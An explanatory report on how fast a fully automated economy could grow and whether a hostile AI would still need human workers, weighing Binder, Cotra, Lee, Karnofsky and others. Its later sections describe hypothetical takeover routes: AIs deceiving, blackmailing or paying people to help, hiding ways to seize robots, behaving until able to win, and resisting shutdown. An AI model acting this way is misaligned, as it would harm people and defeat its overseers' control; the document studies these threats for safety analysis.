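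Their other estimate is about the same. Each year, US manufacturing adds value equal to roughly half the worth of its buildings and equipment, so it could in principle reproduce them in two years. Better management by AI could shorten that to a year or less.

Both estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. One line in the same appendix gives "a few years" instead. In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, one of the authors acknowledged that the analysis assumes people reinvest everything they produce. People now reinvest about 20%, and at that rate doublings would take five times as long. The payback calculation also values robots' work at today's wages. As robots became common, an hour of their work would sell for less, so a robot would take longer to earn back its price unless robots became cheaper too.

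Binder avoids the problem with wages by tracking what industries need from one another. His main source is the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Steelmakers buy ore and electricity, for example, and machinery makers buy steel. He added the buildings and equipment that each industry uses, replaced all workers with robots and computers, and calculated the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together:

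x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists every industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Consumers get nothing, so g is the maximum possible growth rate. Suppose an economy has only one industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of inputs, wears out 10 cents of equipment, and requires a dollar's worth of equipment in total. That leaves 50 cents for expansion, so g is 0.5 and output doubles in about 1.4 years.

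With the real tables, allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, he finds a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run at the pace of a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. The doubling time rises to 20 months if people reinvest only half of output, and to a little over two years if robots and computing cost ten times his main estimate and factories keep today's hours. He expects reinvestment to rise far above today's level, because nobody would have to find workers for a new factory.

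Today's economy couldn't grow that fast at first, because it makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods. Binder ran another model that starts from current US production and keeps consumption at or above its present level. In that model, machinery and metal output double within months, but power stations and grids take longer to expand. Under his most plausible assumptions, energy output takes four to five years to double for the first time, and the next doubling takes about half as long. If people reinvest only 30% of output and new plants take a year to come into use, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

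Even the slow start would be fast by historical standards, since doubling in four and a half years means growing about 17% a year. If factories ran at the emergency pace, there would be more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster over time as manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply. Based on other industries, they think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, and the first three took a year each, nine doublings would take just over five years and multiply the number of robots by 512. They suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days. Fruit flies show that small, complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that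 anyone could design machines that copy themselves as quickly and also do useful work. One commenter noted that today's solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy needed to make replacements. A solar-powered industry couldn't double faster than that without better panels.

### What if some work still needs people?

All these doubling times assume full automation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, warned in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* that if AI could automate only 99% of what scientific progress requires, the last 1% could hold back everything else.

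Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the ones that remain. AI would help them learn those jobs by directing their work. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks too.

That reply depends on how much work remains and who can do it. If only half of the freed workers could switch, the limit would be about tenfold. If robots could do none of the dexterous third of industrial work, the existing industrial workforce could support only a threefold rise before needing recruits from elsewhere. Extra workers also can't shorten some delays, such as waiting for a regulator's approval, one of Karnofsky's examples. But Binder's growth rates require no new science once suitable robots exist, so slow research would mainly delay the start of that growth.

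Computer chips could be a bottleneck too. A commenter on Binder's series suspected that manufacturers would struggle to double their output of the most advanced chips every year. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long construction times by building more plants at once. He doubted that chips would be a bottleneck, but he hadn't studied the question in detail and acknowledged that his data might hide the problem because it groups chips with other products. He also assumes that AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain, and accepts that the cost could slow growth considerably if it needed a thousand times as much.

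Vasco Grilo made a broader objection when he shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. He is right that a maximum growth rate isn't a forecast, since governments could restrict robots and people could choose to consume more. Binder expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would grow far richer than its neighbours. The input-output tables can't support this political judgement, but they do make it hard to argue that a fully automated economy would be physically unable to grow quickly. Binder concludes that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he allows that they may be right.

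## Whether an AI seeking power would still need human workers

If full automation comes late or never, an AI that turned against people would still depend on them to keep it running. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, pointed out in an essay there that a rogue AI would start with no workers, infrastructure or raw materials of its own. Few if any robots, he added, can repair a power line or replace a failed server. The argument that this dependence keeps people safe has three premises:

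1. AI needs a continuing supply of chips, electricity and repairs.
2. Only people can provide that supply.
3. People could withhold it from a hostile AI, and they would.

If all three hold, an AI that attacked humanity would soon stop working.

The first premise is true of any AI that runs on hardware like today's, because power stations break down and chips eventually fail. But an AI could put off some of these needs. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AIs could at first multiply by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. An AI with a large data centre might manage without new chips for some time, though it would need electricity constantly.

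### When could machines replace the people?

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient when it and its machines could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour, mental or physical. Her test is to imagine that everyone on Earth suddenly died. Self-sufficient AIs would keep copying themselves indefinitely, so their robots would have to repair the grid, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build new power stations. The AIs would need robots already in place as well as the skill to use them. An AI might be able to run a power station with robots, but if the owners had kept human crews, it would have no robots there when the crews died.

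In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Cotra and Lee debated that forecast later that year in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, for Asterisk magazine. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

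Lee's doubts come from watching simpler robots spread slowly. Six years earlier he had reported on Starship, whose wheeled delivery robots carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, yet they still aren't everywhere, perhaps because upkeep was costly and margins were thin. He expects humanoids to have the same trouble. A human body can work for decades, but nobody will want a robot that has to return to the factory every week because a part such as an elbow motor has worn out.

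He also expects people to keep a small part of nearly every job. A specialised machine is usually cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, so a firm will use one for 99% of the work and pay somebody to do the rest, such as bringing it boxes of parts. These leftover tasks are scattered around the world. Somebody has to be at the mine in Chile if AI needs a mineral from it, for example, and somebody has to crawl under a building to connect a fibre-optic cable.

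Chip plants are another problem because they depend on their workers' tacit knowledge. Thousands of people in Taiwan look after specific things, such as the settings that keep one machine from going wrong. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

Cotra thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do. If so, smarter AI could make existing robot designs useful. The Apple study supports her, since a newer model more than doubled the success rate of the same simulated set-up. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she predicts that within a couple of years AI will be able to continue AI research without people, at least slowly. A few years after that, she expects human researchers will only get in its way. She thinks the resulting systems could learn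 to operate robots and run chip plants from far less data than today's AI needs.

She replies that companies will train AI on tacit knowledge because they badly need more chips, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure that replacing people would make chip plants much more productive, but he agreed that companies would try. His thought experiment is also probably harsher than reality, because it removes every worker before any AI has learned from them. An AI that had helped to run a plant for years would already know much of what its engineers know.

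The last 1% is a more serious obstacle. Cotra herself observes that removing all the people from any major industry would still reduce its output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters have greatly increased what a farmer can produce, but they would stand idle if nobody operated them. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could produce anything at all in an industry without people, however slowly. An industry can become more productive for decades without reaching that point.

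But Lee expects people to keep the last 1% largely because they are cheaper than robots. An AI that sought independence could accept the extra cost, or keep replacing robots that broke down every week. Lee acknowledges that this could work if the AI needed only a thousand robots. His argument therefore gives a stronger reason to think that ordinary firms would keep employing people than to think that an AI couldn't manage without them.

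Much depends on how many robots an AI would need. Cotra thinks millions of bodies could sustain a reasonably large AI population, while Lee's figure is 100 million to a billion, which he thinks would take 10 to 20 years to build after a good prototype. Epoch AI estimates that factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged. At that rate, the quality of the robots would be a bigger obstacle than their number if Cotra is right, but production alone could take more than a decade on Lee's figure. Finding out whose figure is closer would require tracing the mines, factories and repair crews that AI relies on, which Cotra has called for.

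Cotra also thinks a very capable AI might avoid the need for large robots by directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Bacteria show that such things can exist, and some double their numbers in under an hour, but it doesn't follow that anyone could design a version that builds computers. The early experiments would also need people or robots to carry them out. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but suspects it could take decades.

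So the second premise is true today, but people disagree about how long it will stay true. Lee said that fast growth in the number of humanoid robots would make him expect self-sufficient AI sooner, especially if they were cheap and reliable. Shipments have grown quickly in 2026, but reliable humanoids doing paid work are still rare.

### How many people would an AI need?

An AI might be able to take power while it still needed some human workers. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She argues that if the number fell to thousands, a hostile AI could keep running with the help of that small group, whether they were coerced or willing. Paying 1,000 people a million dollars each per year would cost $1 billion a year, which a large company could afford, while paying ten million people the same would cost $10 trillion, about a third of US GDP.

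Lee doubts that thousands of people would ever be enough, because the remaining tasks are spread over so many places. He can imagine a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do as it tells them, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people to keep it going. He expects such a society to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

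The earpieces could also make individual workers easier to replace. If only 5,000 engineers knew how to keep the world's chip plants running, they could stop production by refusing to work. But if an AI could talk any competent novice through the same job, a strike would fail unless most of the possible replacements refused too. Workers could therefore lose bargaining power even if the AI needed as many of them as before. The effect would be smaller in jobs that depend on manual skills that take practice to learn.

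### Could people refuse, and would they?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it is a "major misconception" that an AI would need robots to seize control. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by using words to get millions of others to fight for them. An AI could do the same if it could entice or coerce people. But those rulers' followers often expected to share in the victory, or feared others who did. An AI would have to create similar incentives, and people who were divided about a human leader might unite against a machine.

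Karnofsky makes a related argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), without assuming that AI is any smarter than people. He supposes that training an AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needed 10^16 operations a second, the top of Erdil's range for the human brain, they could run about 3 million, which is still more than the number of people any company employs.

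In Karnofsky's account, these AIs could earn money through research or trading and pay, deceive or blackmail people into helping. Human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. Authorities would find it hard to shut down something that looked like an ordinary business. The AIs could also help manufacture robots and leave hidden ways to take control of them later.

Lee found it implausible that AIs could build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation, as the essay described. Replying to readers in Understanding AI, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. He argued that it would still need permits for large factories, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Employees would work out that they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need a port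 and an airport before anyone could build a factory there. Secret workshops could make small arms, but not all the heavy equipment a global war requires.

Lee's reply works well against the idea of a secret army, but less well if companies and governments build the robots openly for their own purposes. Karnofsky thinks the open route is more likely. In his scenario, people put AI in charge of businesses, vehicles and weapons because it benefits them, and the AIs mostly behave until they are in a position to win. Lee agrees that handing everything over to AI would be dangerous, and recommends keeping it away from weapons and key infrastructure. An industrial explosion would make his advice hard to follow, since countries that ignored it could grow much faster.

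Refusing to support AI would also become more harmful as people came to rely on it. Shutting down data centres that ran hospitals, banks and food deliveries would do immediate harm. Leaders would have to accept that harm, possibly before they knew whether the AI was hostile. Shutting down one country's data centres would also achieve little if other countries kept theirs running.

An AI that needed human workers could try to persuade people to help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. Elite debaters moved people's opinions on British policy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by nearly 5 points more. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence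 and AI by 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with about 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Most of AI's effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

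Covert persuasion was much less effective in a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved support by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds that people outside experiments rarely listen for long. When one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections sent voters messages from a chatbot, only 1.7% replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

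These are poor results for anyone trying to win an election, but an AI looking for helpers could choose the most receptive people. At the campaign's rates, messages to ten million people would lead to 170,000 replies and at least 17,000 long conversations. That could matter if an AI needed only thousands of workers. But chatting to a bot or giving a few pence to Save the Children is very different from helping an AI against humanity, and the fading of these effects is a problem if the AI needs its workers for years.

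Wages may matter more than persuasion. Most people who maintain power stations do it because it is their job, and they don't need to share the owner's aims or even know who the owner is. One of Lee's readers noted that warehouse staff already follow computer-generated instructions on what to pack, and drivers follow the routes shown on their phones. The third premise is therefore weaker than it seems, because people would have to notice that they were working for a hostile AI before they could refuse.

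### Extinction and loss of control

An AI's dependence on human workers protects people more against extinction than against losing control. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, argues that an AI could rule over people without any robots, but would need machines that run without human help once no people were left. Cotra agrees that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. But she thinks they might well take over the world while people still did essential physical work.

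Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a team that tried to show that AI couldn't cause human extinction. They concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he writes that an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that could bring it about, win human help while hiding its plans, and be able to operate without human support. The last is necessary because some people would survive the initial collapse of society.

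Self-preservation would restrain only an AI that valued its own survival and judged its needs correctly. An AI that didn't care what happened to it afterwards, or wrongly believed its robots could replace human workers, might attack anyway. Vermeer's fourth condition applies even to an AI with no interest in surviving, because it would still have to last long enough to succeed.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that people would lose control first and probably never regain it, so the AI could take as long as it liked. For example, it could have people build the robots that would replace them. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the AI would keep control. Until the robots were ready, the AI would be exposed to strikes, sabotage and power cuts, and lesser threats have brought down human regimes that looked secure.

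According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios explains that AI would first have to become much better at planning far ahead on its own, concealing what it does, escaping human supervision, breaking into important real-world systems and stopping people from switching it off. An AI could do all of this through a computer, so slow progress in robotics would be weak evidence that people were safe from losing control.

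### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and workers spend much of that money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If machines took over these roles, firms and governments would have less reason to look after people. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

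Weak robots would slow the process. As long as the economy needed builders, nurses and electricians, they would still earn wages, pay taxes and be able to strike. If remote work turned out to be a poor substitute for physical work, those workers might even be paid more. Armies would also still need soldiers for whatever drones couldn't do.

AI could do much of the work of government without robots, including drafting laws, assessing taxes and watching for unrest. Better surveillance could help a government stop a strike before it began. Doing essential work also hasn't always given people power. Enslaved people grew the cotton that supplied the mills of the Industrial Revolution, and migrant workers who can't vote build much of the Gulf states' infrastructure today.

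Redistribution might keep people comfortable after their labour lost its value, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would leave them dependent on the state. People would live on payments from a government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and needed little from its citizens. Pensioners in today's democracies are a partial counterexample, since they have kept a good deal of political influence without working. But they vote in countries that still depend on other people's work, as every democracy so far has.
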